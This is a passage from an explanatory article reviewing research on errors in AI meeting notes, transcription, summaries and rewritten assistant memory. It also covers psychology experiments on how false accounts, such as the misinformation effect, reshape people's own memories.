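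None of these experiments tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as their customers use them. More agreeable answers also may not make people trust an assistant more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions felt no closer to it than people whose chatbot did not, and they did not accept more of its impossible suggestions in a separate task. They accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

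### Forgetting what nobody mentions

If the notes omit the objections, the people who were in the room may not be able to supply them from memory. Research on conversation suggests that hearing a partial account can make the rest harder to recall. When a person recalls one detail of an event, related details that they don't recall become harder to remember later than if they had recalled nothing. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. It also happens to people who are only listening, in which case it is called socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting. The usual explanation is that listeners silently recall the event along with the speaker.

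*Memory's Malleability* (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, 2012) describes an experiment that Coman, Manier and Hirst published in 2009. Strangers who had been living in New York on 11 September 2001 talked about their memories of that day. Afterwards, speakers had more trouble remembering details they hadn't mentioned but that were related to what they had said. Their listeners had the same trouble, even though their own experiences and memories of the day were different.

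If notes work in the same way, someone who was at the October meeting and reads "The team decided to switch to the cheaper supplier" could find it harder to recall the exit clause. Her memory of an unrelated item, such as the holiday rota, should be unaffected. But the studies that Brown and colleagues review tested conversations between people, not AI summaries. The effect could be weaker with written notes, because a reader who skims them may not try to remember the meeting at all. One study in the review also found more forgetting when speaker and listener were of the same gender, which may mean that a feeling of connection strengthens the effect. Then again, people can reread notes many times but usually hear a conversation once.

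### Human minutes are selective too

People who write minutes have always left things out, often deliberately. Many committees want a record of what they decided, not of who argued. Conversation also affects what people remember. Brown and colleagues report that whoever talks most in a group tends to have the most influence on what the group later remembers, apparently more than someone the others consider an expert. So a company's staff could forget a quiet engineer's objection even when no software is involved.

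This is a fair reply, and the evidence on AI summaries doesn't refute it. Zhong and colleagues did not score human minutes of the same meetings, and Rickman did not ask social workers to summarise the same records, so neither study can show that software omits more than people do or that its omissions are more biased.

The clearer difference is that a model's habits affect every organisation that uses it, not just the committees one secretary works for, and speakers may start to adapt their words to what it picks up. Because these habits are the same everywhere, they are also easier to study. A council can run Rickman's comparison on a model before buying it, but can't easily ask a social worker to write up the same person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, without the social worker noticing.

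## What AI meeting notes get wrong

AI meeting notes can also contain false statements. An error can enter when software transcribes speech or identifies the speakers, when a model summarizes the transcript, or when an assistant answers a question about the meeting. Later stages can then repeat the error, as they did with the March launch date.

### Misrecognised words

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number people said. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured it on simulated company meetings. The researchers work at Otter.ai, which sells an AI notetaker. Given only the audio, a system built from OpenAI models had an error rate of about 16%, and one built from Google's Gemini models about 10%.

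Names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the errors the researchers extracted from the OpenAI transcripts. The payment message type "pacs.008" became "PAX eight", and in one summary the supplier Sonitec became "Sony Tech".

A language model can correct such terms from a list of the company's vocabulary, but it can also introduce new errors. Porada and colleagues tried this on transcripts from an open-source system with a word error rate of about 56%. They told the model to fix vocabulary and not to paraphrase or summarise, yet it deleted about a quarter of the words without marking the gaps. In one passage, an engineer's figure of "like 120" ended up as "like twenty", which a reader would have no reason to doubt. The researchers found no such damage when the original transcript was good.

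### Who said it

To work out who said what, software usually separates the voices in a recording and then names each one. In the first step, it can count too few people, which can put two people's words under one label. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews competitions in transcribing speech from distant microphones. One standard system counted too few people in short office meetings, and another did so at long dinner parties.

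The review also suggests that common tests of summaries miss these mistakes. On the office meetings, the best system had an error rate of about 11% and the worst about 70%, counting words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash then summarised each system's transcripts, with instructions to make clear who said what, and GPT-4o gave the summaries nearly the same scores.

Language models can work around many garbled words, which may explain part of this result. But Cornell and colleagues also randomly shuffled the speaker labels in correct transcripts, and they reported a noticeable drop in scores only for versions with half the words deleted. A summary based on shuffled labels almost certainly credits many statements to the wrong people, so a good score is weak evidence that a summary credits the right ones.

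The Otter.ai study tested attribution more directly by checking who was listed in the notes as responsible for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 160 fictional organisations, with staff, projects, emails and slides, and wrote scripts for their meetings. Other software turned the scripts into 570 hours of audio. Because the researchers had generated the facts, they knew who was responsible for each task. They tested the OpenAI and Gemini systems on 238 of the meetings.

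| What the system received | Assignee accuracy, OpenAI | Assignee accuracy, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 0.485 | 0.069 |
| Audio and its own output from earlier meetings | 0.504 | 0.071 |
| All of the above, plus staff names, voice samples, emails and slides | 0.690 | 0.630 |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so they don't show which system is better. The OpenAI system earned partial credit for part of a name, while the Gemini system had to match the name exactly. The exact-match rule probably explains much of Gemini's very low starting score, since people in meetings rarely call each other by their full names.

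Working from audio alone, the OpenAI system called an employee named Devon Ashby "Bevan" in one meeting and "Devin" in another two days later, so a search of the notes for Devon's tasks would have missed both meetings. In a different meeting it gave a task to "Ryan", though nobody by that name was there. Its own earlier notes barely helped, because they contained the same sort of mistakes. It got Devon's name right only when it had the staff list and voice samples. Even with full context, both systems lost about a third of the marks.

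These figures come from artificial meetings, and Porada and colleagues do not claim that they carry over to real recordings. People who compared short excerpts from real and simulated transcripts picked out the simulated one 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, so the text is fairly realistic. The audio is less realistic, with faster speech and far fewer long pauses than the voice samples it imitates. The simulated emails and slides also contain no typing errors, and a real company's messier files might help less. In a check on eight real meetings, extra context raised the faithfulness score of Gemini's summaries from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, but the check did not cover task assignments.

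Otter.ai also has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that notetakers work better with access to emails, slides and voice samples supports asking customers for that access. But the company did not rank its own product against competitors, and it released the data so that others can repeat the test. The study is good evidence that giving a notetaker the names and voices of staff helps, but weak evidence of how often notes in a real office assign tasks to the wrong person.

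### From a transcript to a summary

A summary can change what people said even when the transcript is perfect. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 summarise 192 text chats between a person and an AI assistant. Human annotators found at least one false or distorted statement in 70% of the summaries. Their error categories included questions rewritten as statements and details attached to the wrong thing. Some summaries mixed up the speakers, although each chat had only two and every turn had a label.

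In 21% of the summaries, the model presented something a speaker had said as a fact. Suppose the manager in the September meeting says, "I've sent the contract to legal." Notes that read "The manager sent the contract to legal" present her claim as fact, though nobody checked it. If she forgot to send it, only "The manager said she had sent the contract" is accurate. Ramnath and colleagues accept that the difference is often harmless, but consider it a problem when the stakes are high, as in a bank's conversation with a client.

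Chats with an assistant differ from meetings, and the annotators applied strict standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often meeting notes fail. However, the same kinds of mistake occur when assistants answer questions about meetings.

### Searching for questions that expose failures

The most detailed evidence on such answers comes from Microsoft. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes MeetingProbe, a collection of 3,009 questions and answers about meetings that the researchers built from 20 transcripts: six from product-design meetings, six from academic research groups and eight from parliamentary sessions. They tested three assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

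Instead of writing a fixed set of questions, they had software search for each assistant's weak points:

1. A planning model picked ten kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. It received the results of earlier questions but never the transcript.
2. Another model read the transcript and wrote a question of each kind that a participant might naturally ask. A further check rejected questions that the transcript couldn't answer.
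3. The assistant answered from the transcript.
4. An evaluator, GPT-5.2, rated the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, without knowing what the question was meant to test. A rating of 3 or below on either counted as a failure.

The search ran for 20 rounds, which allowed up to 200 questions per transcript for each assistant. To balance known weaknesses against untested ones, the software gave each kind of reasoning a score of μ + √(ln N / k), where μ is the share of past questions of that kind that exposed a failure, with near misses counting half, N is the number of questions so far, and k is the number of that kind. After 100 questions, a kind with 10 failures in 40 attempts would score 0.59, while a kind with one failure in four attempts would score 1.32 because it had been tested less.

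| Assistant | All meetings | Product design | Research | Parliamentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 20.2% | 18.3% | 9.5% |

Stronger models failed less often, and all three models did best on parliamentary sessions, where people take turns and speak formally. Office meetings are more like the product-design discussions.

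The software searched for questions the assistants would get wrong, so these percentages are not average error rates. On five of the transcripts, the full search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when it chose the kinds of reasoning at random. Removing the scoring formula only lowered the rate to 6.2%. The choice of questions can matter even more. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 32.4% of the 1,047 questions that at least one of the three assistants had gotten wrong.

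Even the 2.9% doesn't describe everyday use, since nobody sampled the questions employees actually ask. Many of the failures were also mild, and only 27% of those by GPT-5.2-chat were rated 1 or 2. Real use could be worse in other respects, because the assistants worked from clean transcripts without misrecognised words. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The results also depend on an AI evaluator from the same family as the strongest assistant. Khairy and colleagues compared its verdicts with ratings by Claude Sonnet 4 on 90 answers, many of which they had deliberately made worse. About 85% of the failures the evaluator flagged were also failures in Claude's ratings, and it caught 81% of all the failures in those ratings. False alarms could make up a larger share of flagged failures in the actual search, where bad answers were rarer. In another test, the evaluator caught 98% of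 swapped speakers but only 79% of altered numbers, so MeetingProbe probably undercounts wrong figures.

### Eight kinds of false statement

A language model sorted the 1,049 failures, including two duplicates that the researchers later removed, into eight categories. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of failure | Share | What happened | What the assistant reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | An engineer says, "That could be a problem," without saying what | "The engineer said the deadline was unrealistic" |
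| Unjustified numbers or complete lists | 16.9% | People mention two risks | "The team identified three risks" |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | The manager suggests March | "The lawyer suggested March" |
| Overstated decision | 13.4% | "We could aim for March if legal clears it" | "The team agreed to launch in March" |
| Invented or over-specified task | 10.4% | "Someone should check with legal" | "The lawyer will review the launch by Friday" |
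| Wrong order of events | 8.6% | Pricing comes up after the launch date | "The team discussed pricing first" |
| Wrong reason | 4.0% | The lawyer objects to a missing exit clause | "The lawyer objected to the cost" |
| Unsupported list of participants | 3.3% | Two people discuss March | "All six colleagues discussed March" |

Most of these answers state something in the transcript more definitely than the speaker did. The engineer did mention a problem, and the manager did mention March. Speech is full of words like "that" and "it", whose meaning depends on what people were looking at or had said a minute earlier. An assistant that has to give a clear answer may pick one meaning without mentioning that it was uncertain.

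Better models don't reduce every kind of failure equally. The published percentages work out to about 102 misattributed speakers for GPT-4.1-mini, 47 for GPT-4.1 and 19 for GPT-5.2-chat, from similar numbers of questions. For invented tasks, which nobody in the meeting had accepted, the counts are about 52, 29 and 28. GPT-5.2-chat therefore misattributed speakers much less often than GPT-4.1, but invented tasks about as often. The counts are small and each assistant faced different questions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

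### Why false commitments matter more than misspelled words

A misspelled word is often easy to notice. Anyone who works with payments will suspect a transcription error when they read "PAX eight". A false note such as "The team agreed to launch in March" contains no such clue, and a quick search of the transcript even turns up the word "March". A link from the note to the full sentence in the transcript would help only readers who had a reason to follow it.

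People also act on the decisions and tasks in the notes. If the notes record that the team agreed on March, someone may book advertising for March, and because the matter looks settled, nobody will chase the lawyer for clearance. If they record that she promised a review by Friday, she may find out on Monday that she missed a deadline she never accepted.

The strongest objection is that some single-word errors are just as serious. Dropping "if" can turn a possibility into a decision, changing "120" to "twenty" can ruin a calculation, and a wrong drug name in a medical note can endanger a patient. An error's seriousness depends on whether it would change what someone does and whether a reader would notice it. The word error rate measures neither, since missing "um" counts as much as missing "if". In the Otter.ai study, full context lowered the OpenAI system's word error rate by less than two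 percentage points but raised its accuracy in assigning tasks by about 20. None of these studies measured what the different errors cost a company, so this ranking is based on reasoning rather than data.

### No direct comparison with human minutes

People who take minutes also mishear names and record decisions that nobody quite made. No published study appears to have checked human and AI minutes of the same meetings against the recordings to see which contained more false statements.

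Research on automatic minutes usually treats the human version as the correct answer. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) scored AI minutes partly by how closely they matched human ones. So if a secretary wrote "agreed" when the team had only discussed something, a model that correctly wrote "discussed" could lose marks.

Automatic judges don't solve this problem. Sood and colleagues had two people recheck 741 decisions by an AI judge. When both disagreed with the judge, it had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition for minute-writing software in which GPT-4 rated how well the minutes covered each meeting. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of human evaluators, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

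The nearest comparison of human and AI summaries favours people, but it used material other than meetings. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked readers to rank human summaries alongside those of five recent models, without saying which were which. Readers preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. Earlier studies often favoured models, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to readers mistaking fluent writing for good content.

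None of their five datasets contained meetings. Unlike someone summarising a document, a minute-taker has to write while listening and can't reread the source, so the human advantage could shrink or disappear in a meeting. Researchers could test this fairly with the collection of project meetings behind the 2025 competition, which includes manually corrected transcripts and, for some meetings, as many as 11 sets of minutes that people wrote independently.

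## How a stored memory changes when it is rewritten

Software usually leaves the meeting notes it writes unchanged, but it keeps revising an assistant's memory of a person or project to add new facts and drop old ones. Each revision can also lose a detail or introduce a false one, and the next revision may start from that flawed version.

### Adding, replacing and merging

Suppose the assistant at the invented software company has stored "Launch date: March", and in November the lawyer clears the product to launch in May. The assistant could add an entry, replace the old one, or merge the new date into an entry about the lawyer's objection to the payment supplier's contract.

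| Operation | Memory afterwards | What a reader in January can learn about the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Launch date: March" (September) and "Launch date: May" (November) | The memory gave March as the date until November |
| Replace | "Launch date: May" | Nothing |
| Merge | "The launch moved from March to May because of the lawyer's concerns about the supplier contract" | The date changed, but the reason is invented |

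Adding keeps the most evidence, although a search could bring back the March entry alone. Replacing gives the right date but leaves nothing to explain why someone booked advertising for March. Merging carries an extra risk because the new sentence can connect unrelated facts.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) found such false connections in an audit of 400 memory entries that two systems had written from test conversations. One speaker was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but a system recorded that he had been learning the violin for that long. The researchers judged roughly a fifth of the entries unsupported, even after searching the earlier conversation for support. Language models did most of the judging, but people who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 96% of them.

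### From "You're going" to "You went"

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's memory current by rewriting it in the background, a process it calls dreaming. In the company's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

The update solves the problem of stale memories. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway place that is still open. Using a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning.

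But the rewrite turns a plan into a report of an event. OpenAI describes the change as automatic and does not mention asking the user. Unless the user said something during or after the trip, the software has only the date to go on. If the employer cancelled the trip, the rewrite has made a true entry false. If the software keeps only the new sentence, nobody can tell that it began as a guess.

The guess is harmless when little depends on it and the user would notice a mistake. Someone who never left California loses nothing if ChatGPT suggests restaurants near home. A mistake matters more when an assistant treats the entry as evidence that the trip took place, for example to fill in an expense claim, count days abroad for a tax return, or list recent travel for a doctor. A wrong guess can also stop an assistant from helping. If "You're seeing a cardiologist in July" becomes "You saw a cardiologist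 in July", the assistant has no reason to remind a user who missed the appointment.

Rewriting the memory as "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would avoid most of this. It is just as up to date and adds nothing to what the user said. If it later matters whether the trip went ahead, the assistant could ask.

Other systems also turn plans into events. In Liu and Zhao's audit, a woman aspired to set up a sports academy, and the memory recorded that she was "actively building" one. The researchers also followed memories as two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, repeatedly rewrote them, and checked whether each still correctly presented an event as planned, uncertain or real. The share with a changed status rose from 15.8% when first written to 78.1% by the fourth round for Gemma, and from 12.0% to 92.6% for Qwen. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive because the set of memories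 and some settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain all of it.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Small losses could add up over repeated rewrites. Suppose each rewrite keeps a particular detail with probability 0.98. The chance that the detail survives n rewrites is 0.98^n, which falls to about one half after 34 rewrites and to 0.36 after 50. A system that rewrites its memory every night would reach 50 rewrites in about seven weeks.

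Losing one detail can also make another misleading. Suppose a memory contains both the March date and the condition about legal, and each survives or disappears independently. After 50 rewrites, the chance that both remain is 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%. The chance that only the date remains is 0.36 × 0.64, or about 23%, so the misleading version is more likely than the complete one.

The calculation assumes that:

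- each rewrite works only from the version before it, so a lost detail never returns;
- the chance of survival is the same every time;
- surviving one rewrite has no effect on the chance of surviving the next.

If the software rereads the original conversation for each rewrite, the first assumption no longer holds. Only the latest rewrite can then lose the detail, so the chance that the memory contains it is 0.98 after one rewrite or 50. If the software returned to the original only on every tenth rewrite, the chance would never fall below about 0.82.

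*ConCise* (2026) gives a similar, mathematical argument that facts from early rounds fade when a system keeps rewriting one summary and doesn't find them again, but not when it only appends new conclusions. Rereading the originals, however, requires someone to keep them, and each pass takes longer as they accumulate. OpenAI says dreaming draws on chat history, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether each pass starts from the original chats or from the previous memory.

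### Passing a text from model to model

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what happens when each version of a text is written only from the one before. They gave a 195-word news article about library renovations to Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains and tracked 26 details.

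On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. A constant survival rate of about 0.989 per step would give the same final number but leave 21 details after 20 steps. In the experiment, only about nine were left by then, and the number hardly changed afterwards. The model quickly cut what it treated as unimportant and kept passing on the rest.

Some details also survived much more often than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, while only 35% of dates did. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, compared with 34 steps in the simple model. If memory systems behave similarly, the model's survival rate of 0.98 per step is far too high for a condition such as "if legal clears it".

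*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a related worry with the example of a mild preference that grows stronger each time it is rewritten, until the assistant acts against the user's wishes. A second experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara suggests that certainty can shift in either direction. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more confident and the most confident ones more cautious, so that all ten scored close to 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness.

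The instruction to share "the important parts" invited cuts, and a memory system with better instructions could lose much less. But other chains have also damaged texts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that texts drifted towards similar levels of positivity, difficulty and other qualities. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate a text into another language and back, and found that longer chains and more languages often increased the distortion. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested document editing in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through a few severe errors rather than steady small losses.

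### Rewriting notes or rereading the originals

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of rereading. The study used 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model received the correct solutions and wrote notes on how to solve such puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated the notes after each puzzle, but was still 100% after 50 rounds when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once.

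In a larger set of puzzles, the researchers restricted what the model could do to its notes.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples and write no notes | 76.6% |

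Hiding the old notes raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in them had spread to the new notes. The simple model accounts for lost details but not for errors that cause further errors. Deleting notes also helped, so keeping everything isn't always best.

These notes were lessons about solving puzzles, and facts about a person might hold up better. Memory also helped at first. When Zhang and colleagues let newer models manage their own notes, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5's rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, which was lower than its accuracy without memory.

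### An agent that rewrites its memory overnight

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, November 2026) found much less decay. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days, each with about 130,000 tokens of conversation. Every night it read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then added, updated or merged entries. Its instructions were to keep the newer version when something changed and to note the change. The memory limit rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth. Zou then asked 84 questions about what the user had said, and repeated the experiment with three different conversation histories.

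The agent answered 76% of questions correctly with nightly rewriting, and 14% when it only kept as much of the most recent conversation as would fit. On questions that needed facts from several conversations, it scored 71% with rewriting and zero without it. Rewriting helped, but the alternative was easy to beat because it gave the agent no way to search older conversations.

Facts from the first night were also about as easy to recall as facts from the last. The agent rewrote only the entries it chose to change, so most details probably didn't go through ten rewrites. The growing size limit must have helped too.

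Zou mainly tested whether distorted replay would help the agent generalise, as one theory proposes dreams do for people, and found that it didn't. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages in the transcript. In some runs, Zou did this by inserting passages from *Moby-Dick*, which had no consistent effect on recall. In one run, the agent's memory contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted and nothing from the novel.

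Plausible errors did more harm. When Zou changed names, numbers or other details in 40% of messages, or swapped in messages from earlier days, recall fell to 60%. Even when the correct detail still appeared elsewhere in the transcript, as it often did, the agent answered only 40% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 75% after a clean rewrite. A nightly rewrite may therefore filter out obvious nonsense but store "twenty" when the engineer said "120".

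### Errors in storing, updating and answering

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the assistant stored the wrong fact, failed to update it, or misused a correct one. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that checks each stage separately. The researchers invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years, and generated about 30,000 rounds of conversation between them and an assistant. They listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store or update, and wrote 3,467 questions. GPT-4o graded six systems, five of which appear below. The sixth, a variant of Mem0, scored much like the original.

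| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 15% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47% | 52% | 55% | 22% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 74% | 53% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 82% | 54% | 22% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 94% | 35% | 30% |

The remaining questions went unanswered because the system lacked the information. Missed updates were by far the most common failure at the updating stage, often because the system had never stored the original fact. False updates look rare, at about 1% or less of the updates that were due, but some systems attempted very few updates. Roughly one in ten of the updates Memobase made was wrong.

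Systems that stored more facts also stored more false ones. In some conversations, the assistant mentioned an untrue detail and the user didn't respond to it. MemOS, which stored the most real facts, left out 45% of these details, while Memobase left out 81%. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which is a reason for some caution about its high overall score.

Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports 94.6% correct updates on the same test, with 5.1% missed. On a different test, *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found a major omission in 8.08% of memory updates, a distorted fact in 0.14% and an invented one in 0.01%. If errors were independent, 50 updates at these rates would almost certainly include a major omission and would have about a 7% chance of including a distorted fact.

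### When rewriting helps

The main argument for rewriting is that outdated facts can also mislead. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions in which some facts changed and others stayed the same. The results below are for four of those systems, all running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Type of memory | Facts missing by the end | Changed facts answered with an old version |
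|---|---|---|
| Searches the original text | 0% | 54% |
| Keeps notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 6% |
| Keeps a running summary | 56% | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidates its memory | 97% | 4% |

The system that kept the original text lost nothing, but when something had changed, it gave an outdated answer more than half the time. The consolidating system almost always had the latest version, but it had lost nearly all the facts the researchers checked for. The system in which the model managed its own notes did well on both measures, but this depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o mini, the same design lost 76% of the facts and gave outdated answers half the time.

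None of the systems reliably answered questions about changes, such as what a value had been before or how often it had changed. Models struggled with these questions even when given the full history. An investigator would ask such questions about the launch date. Some databases keep every old version with its dates, which would at least preserve the answers.

Keeping the original text helps only if the software can find the right passage. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) compared original text, extracted facts and summaries on 1,540 questions about long conversations. With the best search method, accuracy was 81% for original text, 77% for extracted facts and 73% for summaries. With a simple keyword search, accuracy fell to 59% for original text and 63% for summaries. Summaries may have done slightly better because they had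 more of the relevant words in each passage.

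## How a false account changes what people remember

People who attended a meeting can sometimes correct an assistant's account of it from memory, but reading a wrong account can distort their own reports of the meeting. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied this misinformation effect mostly through experiments with three stages:

1. People witness an event, usually in a film or a series of slides.
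2. They receive information about the event, some of it false.
3. They take a test on what they originally saw.

A comparison group gets no false information, and the effect is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the invented example, the event is the September meeting, the false information is the line "The team agreed to launch in March" in the notes, and the test is a question in January about what the team decided.

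### A verb and a road sign

The false information can be as small as one verb. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, using "hit", "smashed into" or another verb to describe the collision. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour for "smashed" and 34 for "hit", according to 1Cademy's *Loftus and Palmer (1974) Car Crash Experiment*.

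The verb might have changed only people's guesses about speed, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment. SimpleStudy's *Loftus & Palmer (1974) Effect of Leading Questions (Edexcel A-Level Psychology)* describes three groups of 50 people. One group was asked the "smashed" question, one the "hit" question, and one no question about speed. A week later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but people in the "smashed" group were more than twice as likely as those in the "hit" group to report it.

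Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, used a plainly false detail. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions. One asked some of them whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", and asked the others the same thing with a yield sign. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, everyone chose between a slide with a stop sign and one with a yield sign.

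When the question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly. When it had mentioned the wrong one, 41% did, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The timing of the false information also mattered. In a larger experiment with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose correctly when they read the false question right after the slides. Only 31.5% did when they read it just before the test, which came between 20 minutes and a week later. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weaker memory is easier to alter. If so, wrong meeting notes could do more harm to someone who first reads them long after the meeting than to someone who reads them the same afternoon.

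Other researchers have since reproduced the effect many times. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues repeated the 1978 timing experiment online, using a car crash they made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, and the misled participants again did worse. The first version of *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a statistical review of experiments from 1975 to 2025, found that the effect was reliable but varied widely in size, and attributed about 92% of that variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance.

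### What happens to the original memory

These experiments show that people's reports change, but not what happens to the memory behind the report. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations.

| Explanation | Why someone who saw a stop sign reports a yield sign |
|---|---|
| Overwriting | The yield sign has replaced the stop sign in her memory |
| Blocked access | She has both signs in memory, but the yield sign comes to mind more easily |
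| Source confusion | She remembers the yield sign from the question and thinks she saw it |
| Repeating the suggestion | She remembers the stop sign, or never noticed a sign, and gives the answer the question supplied |

Loftus and colleagues tested whether people who chose the wrong sign were knowingly going along with the questionnaire. After 90 students had chosen between the slides, the researchers explained the experiment and asked each student which sign they had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. The rest were apparently not hiding a correct memory, but some may have had no memory of the sign at all. When the researchers asked other students to fill in a diagram of the scene, just over half drew or named the right sign, even though the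 diagram included a car to draw their attention to the junction.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that people with no memory of the detail could produce the whole effect. Suppose 100 people watch a film in which a man picks up a hammer, and only 40 remember the hammer. If they must choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, the other 60 guess and 30 of them guess right, so 70 people answer correctly. Now suppose all 100 have also read that the tool was a screwdriver. Of the 60 who don't remember the hammer, 40 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The other 20 guess, and 10 are right. The number of correct answers falls to 50, although nobody's memory of the hammer has changed.

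McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the false answer from the test. In this example, people would choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. Reading about a screwdriver doesn't help with that choice, so misled people should do worse only if the false information has damaged or blocked their memory of the hammer, but they did about as well as people who hadn't been misled.

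This result showed that the standard test can't prove that false information harms the original memory. It also made wholesale overwriting unlikely, but did not show that the memory is unaffected. In later experiments with the modified test, misled people were just as accurate as others but took longer to answer, which suggests that the false detail interfered. Other researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each item and again found distorted reports. Their results suggested that the original memory was harder to reach, but could not rule out overwriting in some cases.

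There is also evidence for source confusion, a failure to remember correctly where a piece of information came from. In an experiment by Meade and Roediger, people recalled objects that only a fellow participant had mentioned, even when they could name the other person as the source. The causes are probably mixed. Wiechert and colleagues concluded that a wish to go along with the experimenter may play some part but that memory plays a substantial one, and the fifty-year review has a similar conclusion.

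In January, the explanation makes little difference, because the person gives the wrong date either way. It could matter once somebody plays her the recording. Hearing it might bring back her memory of the condition about legal if that memory was only hard to reach, but if the memory is gone, she can accept the recording as proof and still won't remember the moment.

### Altered versions of people's own reports

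In most of these experiments, the false detail seems to come from somebody else. In 2016 Kevin Cochran, Loftus and two other psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, published two experiments in which it seemed to come from the witness. In what they called memory blindness, people fail to notice that someone has altered a report of their own memory, and later remember the altered version.

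The idea grew out of research on choice blindness, which *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) defines as a failure to notice when what people are later told they chose differs from what they chose. In a supermarket, two thirds of shoppers did not notice when researchers gave them a taste of the jam they had rejected and presented it as the one they preferred. People who had chosen the more attractive of two faces noticed a switched photograph only 26% of the time, and some justified their choice with details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had turned down.

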